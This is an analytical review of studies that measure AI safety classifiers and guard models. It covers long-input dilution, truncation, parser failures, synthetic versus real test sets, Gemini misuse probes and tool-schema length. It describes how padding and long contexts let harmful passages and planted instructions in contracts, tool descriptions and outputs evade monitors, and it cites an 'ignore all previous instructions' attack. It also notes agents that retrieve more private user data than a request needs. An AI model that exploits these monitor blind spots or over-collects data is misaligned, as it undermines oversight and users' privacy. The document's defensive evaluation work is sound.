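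The operator may not need to separate the effects of dilution and length before acting, because splitting the input addresses both. Each piece is shorter, and harmful text makes up a larger share of the piece that contains it. At 32,768 words, checking 256-word pieces raised the six models' F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, from 40 to 78. But a mistaken flag on any piece causes the whole input to be flagged. The false alarm rate was 45% with 256-word pieces and 75% with 64-word pieces, which require 512 separate checks.

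### Answers the software can't read

At 32,768 words, a program could not find a verdict in 39.71% of WildGuard's answers and 36.03% of Nemotron Guard V3's. Chen and colleagues scored each of these answers as wrong, so it counted as a miss if the text was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless.

A deployed system has to act on an unreadable answer, and it can't deliberately choose the wrong verdict because it doesn't know the right one. If it lets the input through, the published recall is correct but the published false alarm rate is too high. If it blocks the input, the published false alarm rate is correct but the published recall is too low.

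The paper's figures allow a rough calculation of the difference. WildGuard gave about 1,509 unparseable answers to 3,800 inputs, of which 2,200 were harmful and 1,600 harmless. It got only about 689 harmless inputs wrong, so at least 820 of the unparseable answers must concern harmful ones. The same reasoning gives ranges for both models:

| Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | WildGuard | Nemotron Guard V3 |
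|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers count as misses | 0.1% | 17% |
| Unreadable answers are left out | 0.1–0.3% | 24–45% |
| Unreadable answers block the input | 37–69% | 46–79% |

WildGuard almost never gave a readable "unsafe" verdict, so its failure is real. But a system that blocks an input whenever WildGuard's answer is unreadable would stop at least 37% of the harmful inputs instead of one in a thousand, with a false alarm rate of 43%.

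The same fault can make comparisons between models misleading. On an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful conversations, YuFeng-XGuard had a recall of 10.62%, by far the lowest of the six models. Chen and colleagues explain that 88.1% of its answers were unparseable, because the examples led the model to depart from its answer format.

An evaluation script can run without errors even when its parser misreads the model's answers. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) describes a test of language models on security logs in which a mismatch between the answers and the parser lowered the measured accuracy. The script finished normally, and the only way to find the fault was to read the raw answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) shows a good way to report results when some answers can't be parsed. It gives its results with those answers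 left out, counted as safe and counted as harmful. The choice of judge prompt moved the measured harm rate by an average of 11.5, 11.5 and 13.7 points under the three rules. For one of the six models tested, the shift ranged from about 4 points to 8.8, depending on the rule.

### Missing text, changed labels and visible joins

Most guard models have a fixed input limit of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on an open guard model. Software often truncates longer inputs. For instance, *CourtGuard* (2026) compared several guard models and truncated one multilingual guard's inputs to 512 tokens before translating them.

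Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful passages in short texts but receives only the first 2,048 tokens of a 16,000-token input. If the passage is equally likely to appear anywhere in the input, the classifier receives it about 13% of the time, and recall falls to roughly 12%. On a graph, this would look just like severe dilution. Placing every passage at the start would reveal that truncation caused the drop, because recall would return to about 90%.

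Cutting inputs to fit the token limit may explain part of ShieldGemma's failure. Chen and colleagues found that it flagged nothing, harmful or harmless, at 16,384 and 32,768 words, both far above its limit of 8,192 tokens. Its decline accounts for about 3 of the 51 points by which average recall fell. But its recall had already dropped from 41% to 7% before inputs reached the limit, so cutting can't explain the whole decline.

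The position of the harmful passage affects recall even when no text is cut. For user prompts of 256 words, recall was about 7 points higher when the passage was at either end than when it was in the middle. At 16,384 words, the gap was 31 points. Two tests with the same lengths and passages could therefore measure quite different drops in recall just because one put every passage in the middle. A tester should report each position separately, or at least mix the positions in the same proportions at every length.

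A passage pasted into an unrelated document also leaves a visible join, and the classifier may react to the join instead of the harm. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, tested for this with classifiers that look for instructions hidden in legal contracts. They inserted two harmless texts in the same way as the attacks: an ordinary clause about notices, and a request that AI reviewers mention the contract's date. For attacks that were worded like contract clauses and that it recognised in isolation, a classifier from Horizon Labs flagged 54% of the contracts containing them, but it also flagged 38% of the same contracts with the harmless insertions. Much of its apparent detection was therefore a response to the edit, or to any mention of an AI reader.

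Chen and colleagues have a similar safeguard, since they embedded harmless passages as well as harmful ones. They have less protection against the possibility that embedding a passage changes its correct label. "How do I pick this lock?" is a request when a user types it alone, but in the middle of an encyclopedia article on burglary it might be a quotation, and a classifier that lets it through might be right. People who don't know the original labels could judge a sample of the long versions, and the researchers could then drop the passages whose labels changed.

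### The same length with different filler

Length and dilution don't fully explain the failure, because the content of the filler also matters. Liu tested this in the code-number task by changing the filler while holding the length and the position of the answer fixed. With random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence as filler, a small model's accuracy stayed between 96% and 100% from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With similar statements about other code numbers, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a conflicting number for the same item.

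Filler may affect a safety classifier differently than it affects a search for one particular fact, because the classifier checks for any sign of harm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, recall was 2 to 4 points higher at every length when the filler was Wikipedia text on the same topic as the harmful passage than when it was random Wikipedia text. They suggest that related text keeps the classifier sensitive to the subject.

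*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite. Some chatbots look up documents and add them to the user's question before answering. When the researchers added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful questions, five guard models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of the questions. For three of the five models, relevant documents changed more verdicts than random ones did. The two studies measure different things, since this one counts changed verdicts, which can be corrections.

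That difference also affects what She and colleagues conclude about length. They consider length an unlikely main cause because one document caused most of the changed verdicts and further documents added few. But for Llama Guard 3, the share of changes that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one rose from 50.4% with one document, where new errors and corrections almost cancel out, to 75.1% with ten, where there are three new errors for every correction. Its recall could therefore keep falling even while the number of changed verdicts hardly moved. Adding the first document also changes the prompt template, so testing the new template without a document would help to isolate the cause.

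Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the long-text failure depends on the filler. They repeated their experiment with real chatbot conversations, computer code and Chinese Wikipedia. The first row below averages their main results for the same six models.

| Filler | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 78.6% | 28.8% | 49.8 |
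| Conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | 41.3 |
| Code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 33.0 |

Recall falls every time, but the sizes of the falls are much less certain than their decimal places imply. The three new tests share 800 passages, divided among eight lengths and two labels, which leaves about 50 harmful passages at each length. Six models judged each passage, so each recall figure should rest on about 300 verdicts, and every figure for the new fillers is a whole number of 300ths. Those verdicts aren't independent, because a subtle passage is hard for all six models. The margin of error on each fall would be about 7 points if the models' errors were unrelated and about 18 if they always erred together.

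The fall is clear for all three fillers even with the wider margin. But the fall with Chinese text may not be smaller than the fall with English text, because 49.8 and 33.0 are less than 18 points apart. The English row also uses different passages. Chen and colleagues don't mention filtering the new fillers as they did the English text, and real chatbot conversations can contain harmful material of their own.

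Comparing results at a single length shows the effect of content more clearly. At 256 words, recall on the same passages was 83.7% in code and 68.7% in conversations. The length, share and amount of harmful text were the same, so something about the filler caused the 15-point difference. Perhaps a harmful sentence stands out among lines of code, or code makes the models flag more text of every kind. False alarm rates for each filler would help decide between these explanations.

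### Growing a real document instead of padding it

Heimann and colleagues varied the length of the text without adding filler or joining separate passages. They picked 300 starting points in the middle of real commercial contracts and cut 24 excerpts of increasing length from each, the shortest just two tokens long. Each excerpt contains all the shorter ones from the same starting point. The contracts had no planted attacks, so the researchers treated any flag as a false alarm, and there was no harmful passage for the added text to dilute.

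The classifiers responded differently to excerpt length. Two of them, one from deepset and one built on a small model called DistilBERT, flagged almost every excerpt once it reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. The flag rate of Meta's Prompt Guard 1 fell by 37.3 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens. TestSavant's classifier had a steady flag rate at every length, and most of the others flagged almost nothing.

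This design removes several of the doubts about padded texts, but an excerpt's content still changes with its length. A longer excerpt contains more clauses, any of which might trigger a flag. Short excerpts also tend to stop mid-sentence, so Prompt Guard 1 may react to the broken sentences rather than the short length. Cutting only at the ends of sentences would test that. The design measures false alarms and covers only short texts. To study misses, a researcher could start from a document that contains a harmful passage and extend the excerpt outwards from that passage.

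That version would also need to score each attack alone, to check whether the classifier can detect it without the surrounding text. Heimann and colleagues made this comparison by scoring each attack both alone and inside a contract, in windows of at most 512 tokens for most of the classifiers. An older classifier from Protect AI flagged three of four bluntly worded attacks when they appeared alone. Inside contracts, it flagged those three only 2% of the time, so the surrounding text must have made the difference. It flagged none of the five attacks written in the style of a contract, even alone, so shortening or splitting the document wouldn't help it catch those.

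## Do results on synthetic inputs match results on real ones?

The contract experiments planted artificial attacks in real documents, and most of the other tests so far used entirely artificial text. Researchers have to run the same classifiers on both artificial and real inputs to find out whether results on one predict performance on the other. This is hard with safety classifiers because companies rarely share real attacks. Photographs are easier to collect, and image classification researchers made the comparison on a large scale in 2020.

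### Artificial and natural changes to photographs

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers name the main object in a photo, using the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. For the artificial tests, they altered existing photos with noise, blur, simulated fog, or tiny changes computed to fool a classifier. For the natural tests, they used unaltered images that differ from the originals in other ways. One set, ImageNetV2, came from repeating the original collection procedure years later. Other sets show objects in varied scenes or contain neighbouring frames from a video.

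Comparing raw accuracies would be misleading, because a classifier that does better on ordinary photos usually does better on changed ones too. The researchers therefore fitted a curve, $\beta$, to 78 ordinary classifiers. It gives the accuracy to expect on the changed photos from a classifier with a given accuracy on the standard ones. A classifier's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

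$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose ordinary classifiers with 80% accuracy on the standard photos get 68% on the new ones. A classifier that scores 80% and 71% then has an effective robustness of 3 points. One that scores 90% and 76% has none if ordinary classifiers with 90% accuracy on the standard photos also get 76% on the new ones.

Among classifiers with special training, effective robustness to noise, blur and similar distortions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photos, so it could account for about 6% of the variation in the latter. For robustness to changes computed to fool a classifier, the correlation was −0.05. Accuracy on the standard photos was a much better guide, predicting accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly for the 78 ordinary classifiers, though all of them did worse on the new photos.

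These correlations are for averages over many distortions, and Taori and colleagues caution that a specific distortion might correlate more closely. Robustness to blur or changed brightness was more closely correlated with robustness on the new sets of photos. But classifiers trained on blurred or brightened images gained little on those sets, so the correlation doesn't mean that improving one kind of robustness improves the other. Training against computed changes helped with neighbouring video frames, where classifiers trained this way were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected. But it also lowered general accuracy so much that one common type of classifier ended up 8.5 points less accurate on the frames than without the training.

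In a study by Hendrycks and colleagues from the same period, artificial changes helped more. They trained classifiers on heavily distorted photos and tested them on paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Taori and colleagues analysed these classifiers and found that the one trained on the best combination of distortions scored 11.2 points higher than expected. The renditions may resemble the distortions more than new photos do, since both change an object's texture but leave its shape recognisable. Whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones therefore depends on the kind of natural change.

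Taori and colleagues also examined a set of real photos that other researchers had selected because one classifier got them wrong. Classifiers weaker than that one scored close to chance on these photos. Among stronger classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on standard photos came with at least 8 extra points on the selected ones. A tester who keeps only the attacks that fool one guard model would create the same problem. That model's miss rate would be high because of how the attacks were chosen, and a slightly different model could appear to be a huge improvement.

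### False alarms on real and constructed prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested 16 classifiers, most of them probes, on nine sets of prompts. Only one set contains prompts as users sent them. It mixes short coding requests from Google's products with some of Gemini's training data. To make the long harmless prompts, the researchers took real coding requests and added whole code repositories until each prompt was nearly as long as Gemini accepts.

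Another set consists of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Every classifier raised more false alarms on these questions than on ordinary coding requests, with a median rate of about 9% compared with 0.5%. An operator who assumed a 9% rate for her own traffic would overestimate her false alarms by a factor of about 18, unless most of her users asked about security.

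Google has put misuse probes into production in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed that work but do not report a miss rate for those probes in use. The miss rate is harder to estimate from traffic than the false alarm rate, because almost all traffic is harmless and missed attacks raise no flag for anyone to count.

### An 88% miss rate at 900,000 tokens

The study's best-known result concerns long prompts. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, whereas the simplest probe counts them all equally. This table gives the results for some of the 16 classifiers:

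| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax probe, first version | 8.35% | 0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
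| MultiMax probe, second version | 9.51% | 0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Only three of the 16 classifiers (the attention probe, the simple averaging probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) missed a larger share of the long attacks than of the short ones, so the first row doesn't show that long inputs defeat safety classifiers in general. The other 13 missed a smaller share. The long set contains different attacks from the short set, and they are probably easier to recognise, since extra code is unlikely to have helped all 13 classifiers. If so, the effect of length on the attention probe was larger than the 78-point gap.

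The size of the gap depends heavily on prompt length. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the long attacks similarly. The short attacks have fewer than 10,000 tokens. The study has no results for a 20,000-token request, which falls between the two.

A simple calculation shows why the 88% figure might not apply there. Suppose an attention probe gives one harmful token $r$ times as much weight as each harmless one. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, the harmful token then gets this share of the total weight:

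$$\frac{r}{r+n-1}$$

If $r$ is 100,000, the share is 83% at 20,000 tokens and 10% at 900,000. So the same probe could catch nearly every attack at 20,000 tokens and miss nearly every one at 900,000. Real attacks contain more than one harmful token, and the weights vary, so only a test at 20,000 tokens would give the actual miss rate.

The MultiMax probes avoid dilution by using only the highest-scoring tokens. The two versions shown missed none of the long attacks, but they flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts, because a longer prompt has many more tokens that could score high. An operator who looked only at miss rates would choose one of these probes despite its false positives. The rolling attention probe scores ten-token windows and takes the highest result, which kept both kinds of error low.

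Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, though it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The probe's miss rate fell from 87.88% to 1.34%, a convincingly large drop, but the two figures may not come from exactly the same test. The other long-attack miss rates for the 16 classifiers are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. The 1.34% figure is not, so it may come from a different selection of prompts or an average over several runs.

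The threshold also affects the result. An appendix repeats the tests with a rule that gives misses one-fifth as much weight relative to false alarms. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs, designed one of the probes. That probe missed 9.74% of short attacks and 4.76% of long ones under the main rule, and 23.67% and 30.30% under the second. Long attacks went from easier to harder for a probe of the same design, although with only 231 long attacks, the gap under the second rule could be due to chance. The researchers also used each rule to choose among 100 training runs, so the two pairs of figures may come from differently trained copies of the probe.

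### Probes that recognise familiar test sets

Changes other than length can also make a probe's score misleading. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models' activations at the last token of a prompt. Each probe learned to separate one public set of harmful questions from one public set of harmless instructions. On held-out examples from the same two sets, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%.

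The researchers then tried the probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, two other public collections. Both contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them equals unsafe recall. It ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench. The probes also wrongly flagged between 5% and 21% of the harmless instructions in a new set, so they hadn't simply become stricter about what to flag.

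Wang and colleagues suspected that the probes had learned how harmful questions are typically worded instead of what makes them harmful. To test this, they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each question with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless questions. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless questions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

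A method that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% when the training and test examples came from the same sets, which makes the probes' high scores on familiar data much less impressive. The edited questions are good evidence that the probes relied heavily on wording, although the word counter's scores don't prove that the probes used the same cues.

All of these sets are public benchmarks, so the study compares one artificial collection with another. It also trained each probe on only one source of harmful questions and one of harmless ones. The probes in the Gemini study had more varied training and missed between 8% and 15% of the short attacks in the test set. So the collapse to nearly zero shouldn't be taken as typical of probes in use, but it is still strong evidence against quoting a 99% score from a familiar set as a deployment estimate.

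### Simulated model updates

A probe's inputs can also change when the company updates the language model whose activations it reads. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that safety classifiers "can fail catastrophically under realistic model updates", but their experiment altered embeddings artificially instead of updating a model. The classifier remained confident even when it did no better than guessing, and 72% of its errors were made at a confidence above 80%.

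The strength of the alterations isn't based on a measured update, and the paper lists the usual size of changes in production as an open question. The three kinds of alteration also aren't matched in size. At a strength of 0.02, random noise turns an embedding by about 30 degrees, while moving every embedding in the same fixed direction turns it by about 1 degree. The third kind, a rotation, turns it by 1.8 degrees.

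The result for the fixed direction is also hard to explain. The classifier adds up the numbers in an embedding, each multiplied by a learned weight $w$. If the same vector $\sigma v$ is added to every embedding, the score becomes

$$w^{\top}(z+\sigma v)+b=(w^{\top}z+b)+\sigma w^{\top}v$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts all the scores by the same amount and doesn't change their order. The researchers then rescaled the embeddings to their original length, which should change the order very little at these strengths. The paper measures how often a toxic comment ranks above a harmless one, which depends only on the order, yet it reports a fall to near chance for all three kinds of alteration. Perhaps the code differed from the formula.

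This experiment therefore does not document a failure after a model update. The concern is still reasonable, because a probe trained on one version's activations may not work on another's. A direct test would run the same labelled texts through both versions of the model and score the resulting activations with the old probe.

### When the ranking of classifiers holds

An operator choosing between classifiers may care more about which one is best than about their exact error rates. Heimann and colleagues offer unusually good evidence on this because they tested 11 classifiers for detecting planted instructions on two collections of real contracts: 683 from a company's contract-review product and 510 public contracts filed with the US financial regulator.

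Before any attacks were inserted, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 92% on the production contracts and from 0% to 100% on the public ones. The classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, but their individual rates were less consistent. Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 6% of the public contracts and 17% of the production ones, while an older classifier from Protect AI flagged 2.4% of the public contracts and 0.6% of the production ones. The newer version of the Protect AI classifier flagged 43% of the public contracts and 61% of the production ones, so an operator who upgraded without testing could have made their system almost unusable.

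To measure detection, the researchers inserted nine artificial attacks into 60 contracts from each collection and compared each classifier's scores before and after. The classifiers' ranking was less stable on this measure. All nine attacks concerned service levels. One, for example, told an AI reviewer to report that the contract contained no service-level commitments. When the researchers changed only the attacks' topic, to confidentiality, the newer Protect AI classifier moved from last place to fourth. On the original attacks in the production contracts, the choice of contract accounted for 97.6% of the variation in that classifier's scores, so the inserted text had almost no influence on them.

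A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to about 0 for unrelated ones. The published figures allow this calculation for five pairs of tests:

| Study and measure | What changed between the two tests | Classifiers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimann and colleagues, false alarms | Public contracts to production contracts | 11 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues, recall | HarmBench to AdvBench, for probes with the same training sets | 7 | 0.89 |
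| Heimann and colleagues, detection | Public contracts to production contracts | 11 | 0.61 |
| Heimann and colleagues, detection | Attacks about service levels to attacks about confidentiality | 11 | 0.50 |
| Kramár and colleagues, false alarms | Harmless security questions to ordinary coding requests | 16 | 0.43 |

The three lower figures are very rough because they come from so few classifiers that the true agreement in each case could be anywhere from almost none to strong. The two higher figures come from pairs of quite similar tests, where an operator would expect rankings to hold.

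The correlation for false alarms is high partly because the classifiers' rates vary so widely. Any collection of contracts would easily separate a classifier that flags 1% of them from one that flags 90%. Among the four classifiers with rates between 4% and 18% on both collections, the ranking was much less consistent between the two. The public contracts would help an operator rule out the worst classifiers, but not reliably pick the best of the rest.

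Heimann and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from Anthropic, using a written instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms and separated the attacks perfectly from the unmodified contracts in both collections. That result may rest on fewer contracts than the others. The smaller model's false alarm rates of 1.67% and 5% match one and three contracts out of 60, but no whole number out of 683 or 510. If Opus was also tested on 60 contracts, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to 5%.

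The ranking of classifiers can also change with the task. The study in which She and colleagues added Wikipedia documents to harmful questions also tested the same five guard models on 54,179 chatbot responses. GPT-oss-20B, OpenAI's smaller open model, changed its verdict second least often of the five when judging questions but most often when judging responses. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the questions, the highest rate of the five, but on responses it changed its verdict less often than the other two Llama Guard models.

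The direction of the effect was more consistent, with added documents doing more harm than good for both questions and responses. For questions, 72% of the changed verdicts went from right to wrong on average, and the miss rate rose by 7.3 points. The researchers had no labels for the responses, so they judged 150 changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. Using a different search method to choose the documents mostly changed how many verdicts flipped, and the broad pattern stayed the same.

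### What an operator can carry over

Of the three features, the direction of an effect is the safest to carry over, as long as the operator uses the same classifier. It is much riskier to assume that one classifier's weakness exists in another. In *LongGuard*, Chen and colleagues padded short harmful passages to as many as 32,768 words, and most guard models missed more of the passages as the text grew. But most of the classifiers in the Gemini study did no worse on prompts of 900,000 tokens.

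A ranking of classifiers is useful for drawing up a shortlist when the test and the deployment involve the same task and similar inputs. Small differences between classifiers are less reliable, as is any ranking based on attacks on a different subject.

The size of the measured effect has the weakest support. It changed several-fold even between two collections of real contracts, with the same classifier, threshold and scoring rule. A synthetic test usually differs from deployment in more ways than those two collections differed from each other.

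The evidence is also much better for false alarms than for misses. The Gemini and contract studies both include real harmless inputs, but none of the safety classifier studies here compares recall on constructed attacks with recall on attacks recorded in real use. An operator who wants to predict her miss rate must therefore rely on evidence that one constructed set predicts another, and the probes that fell from 99% to nearly zero show that it may not.

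## What do tests with lengthened tool schemas say about real tool catalogues?

The 40-point drop in recall with 16,000-token schemas is only an invented example. Nobody seems to have published a test that lengthens only the tool schemas a safety classifier reads and measures the change in recall. The nearest evidence comes from studies of guard models judging agent sessions of different lengths, and of agents choosing tools from catalogues of different sizes. Choosing a tool is a different task from judging that choice, so the agent studies are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what the operator will find.

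### What makes a catalogue long

A catalogue can be long because it lists many tools, because each tool takes many arguments (some with nested fields), or because the descriptions are wordy. The 20 cloud-infrastructure schemas in the study of omission constraints came to about 9,600 tokens. In *TSCG*, a paper on shortening tool schemas, Sakizli (2026) tested a catalogue of similar length, about 10,500 tokens per call, but with more than twice as many tools (43).

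A schema's format also adds to its length. In one of Sakizli's examples, a file-search tool's schema takes about 120 tokens in JSON and about 45 in a compact notation. Most of the saving comes from dropping punctuation and repeated field names, but the compact version also loses information because it omits the descriptions of the tool's two arguments.

Sakizli puts the usual length of schemas at 3,000 to 25,000 tokens per call. This general range doesn't show how common each length is, but it suggests that 16,000 tokens is realistic for some operators, though about five times too long for this one.

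Adding a real tool to a catalogue can change which calls are correct, because it gives the agent another option, whereas padding a schema with bland text does not. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models, creates one type of faulty session by adding an outdated tool to the catalogue and having the agent use it. For instance, the agent calls "v1_pay" when the catalogue also contains the current "v2_payment". The same call would not be a fault if "v1_pay" were the only payment tool. Researchers who lengthen a catalogue with real tools therefore have to recheck every label.

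The classifier may also never see the whole catalogue. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes a filter that compares each tool with the user's request and leaves those unlikely to matter out of the agent's prompt. According to Sakizli, Atlassian's mcp-compressor replaces a server's full list with two generic tools, one that fetches a schema and one that invokes a tool, which cuts the initial token count by 70% to 97%. If an agent calls a tool through the second of these, the classifier sees that tool's documentation only if somebody passes it along. The token count of the full catalogue could therefore be a very poor estimate of what the classifier reads.

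### Longer sessions with the same tools

*TraceSafe* comes closest to a direct test, and its main finding seems to contradict the studies of padded text. The researchers had five models carry out multi-step tasks from a public test of tool use, and kept only the sessions without errors. A program then edited these sessions to create 12 types of fault, such as a planted instruction, a leaked password or an invented argument. There are about 90 sessions of each type. Each session stops at the fault, before the faulty call runs, and the classifier has to decide whether something is wrong.

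Chen, Huang and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guards. Average accuracy stayed roughly level for sessions of up to 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. It was also higher for sessions of 15 or more steps than for sessions of five. The researchers' untested hypothesis is that tool definitions make up most of a short session, while the agent's actions and their results make up more of a longer one, so a suspicious action is easier to spot.

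If they are right, the result is quite compatible with harm from longer schemas. These token counts are invented:

| | Tool schemas | Actions and results | Total | Share of actions and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| Longer session, same tools | 3,000 | 9,000 | 12,000 | 75% |
| Short session, longer schemas | 16,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 6% |

Longer sessions and longer schemas both lengthen the input, but they move the share in the last column in opposite directions. If a classifier's recall depended only on that share, it would rise as the session grew and fall as the schemas grew. *TraceSafe* lengthened only the sessions, so it can't show whether longer schemas reduce recall.

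The higher accuracy on long sessions may also come from the faults they contain rather than their length. Each session stops at its fault, so the long sessions are the ones where the fault came late, and some faults can't come early. An agent can't leak data from an earlier tool result until it has such a result, whereas a misleading tool description can cause trouble at the first step. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b caught 94% of these leaks but only 28% of the cases where a tool's description contradicted its name or arguments. If long sessions contain more leaks, average accuracy would rise with length even if no classifier handled long sessions any better. Reporting accuracy for each fault type at each length would show whether length itself helps.

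Many of the classifiers also had little accuracy to lose, and a classifier that gives nearly the same answer every time will look stable at any schema length. When prompted for a plain safe or unsafe verdict without a list of risks to look for, the five specialised guards with open weights caught between 4% and 14% of the faulty sessions, averaged over the 12 fault types. (The paper's own averages for these guards are higher, at 11% to 19%, apparently because they include the result for harmless sessions.) One small general-purpose model, Qwen3-1.7B, flagged 99% of the faulty sessions and all of the harmless ones.

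At a typical four characters per token, 22,000 characters is about 5,500 tokens, so the flat part of the curve gives no evidence about schemas of 16,000 tokens. It does cover inputs of roughly the operator's size if her sessions are short, but it is weak reassurance because many of the verdicts are nearly constant.

### When the harm is in the schema

The results for planted instructions are more useful to the operator. In some sessions the instruction is hidden in a tool's description, and in others it arrives in a tool's output. The table shows how often three classifiers flagged each kind after the researchers gave them a list of risks to look for. (The paper calls this list a "schema", but it has nothing to do with tool schemas.)

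| | Instruction in a tool's description | Instruction in a tool's output | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 20% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59% | 100% | 50% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61% | 93% | 43% |

In another version of the test, the classifiers had to label each session as harmless or as one of four kinds of risk. All 13 general-purpose models recognised planted instructions less often in descriptions (37% on average) than in outputs (75%).

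Location may not be the whole explanation. In the paper's examples, the instruction in a description is to forward the user's email, while the one in an output begins with a command to ignore all previous instructions, which is a much more familiar sign of an attack. Outputs also tend to come later in the text. Moving the same instruction between the two places would separate these causes.

How an operator should read a test of schema length depends on whether the threat is a suspicious action or a poisoned tool description. As a session grows, a suspicious action may become easier to notice, but a poisoned description becomes a smaller part of the text. A classifier could therefore do well on long sessions overall while getting worse at detecting poisoned descriptions. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* argues that its filter would block such attacks, since a poisoned description unrelated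 to the user's request never reaches the model. But an attacker could write a description that resembles common requests, and the classifier would still have to detect it.

Added text can help. Adding the list of risks raised Granite Guardian's average recall over the 12 fault types from 7% to 30%, although its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 14%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that the main obstacle for guard models is reading structured data rather than understanding safety. Scores on their benchmark correlated at 0.80 with scores on a test of spotting made-up details in text written from structured data, but only at 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). These figures come from few models. Even if all 20 classifiers contributed, a measured correlation of 0.05 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.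 But the argument is plausible, and it gives another reason not to estimate the effect of long schemas from tests padded with Wikipedia, since a guard model that copes well with long prose might still cope badly with nested JSON.

### Agents with more tools or longer schemas

Sakizli measured how well agents chose tools and filled in their arguments with full JSON schemas and with compact ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, the compact schemas lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on a synthetic benchmark and by 1.7 points on real schemas from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to agents. Sakizli concludes that the synthetic benchmark predicts real behaviour to within 0.1 points.

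That is much more precise than the data allow. Most conditions in the study consist of 20 tasks run three times each, so one answer in 60 changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. Two effects close to zero will also agree whether or not the benchmark predicts anything. A large synthetic effect that matched a large real one would be much stronger evidence.

A second comparison in the same paper is less tidy. Sakizli tested Claude Opus 4.7 on catalogues that differed in the number of tools and in how heavy, or detailed, each tool's schema was:

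| Catalogue | Accuracy, full schemas | Accuracy, compact schemas | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 tools, light schemas | 76.7% | 80.0% | 3.3 |
| 50 synthetic tools, light schemas | 68.3% | 76.7% | 8.3 |
| 75 synthetic tools, light schemas | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| 100 synthetic tools, light schemas | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0 |
| 43 tools, heavy production schemas | 75.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 |

Sakizli reads this as a benefit that disappears on large synthetic catalogues but persists on heavy production schemas. If so, a researcher who tested only light synthetic schemas could wrongly conclude that schema length doesn't matter. But the rows with no gain have both more tools and lighter schemas than the last row, so we can't tell from the table which of the two explains the missing gain.

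Only the first and last rows hold the number of tools fixed. With full schemas, heavier descriptions lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 75.0%, which is one answer in 60. Accuracy was lowest at 50 tools and recovered at 75 and 100, so it didn't fall steadily as the number of tools grew. After correction for multiple testing, only nine of the study's 107 comparisons were statistically significant. All nine involved small models, so the pattern for Opus could easily be chance.

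In another of Sakizli's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was given up to 50 irrelevant tool definitions while it solved school mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed at about 81%. A capable model can evidently ignore irrelevant definitions. A safety classifier has a harder task, because it may need one of the definitions to judge a tool call and has to identify which one.

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant and relevant tools had different effects on agents that look up more private data than a request requires. In one example, a user asks a banking agent for an update on her finances. By the study's strict standard, her current account balance would be enough, but the agent also retrieves her transactions, savings, cards and personal details. The main measure is the number of tools the agent called divided by the number it needed, so this agent scores 5.

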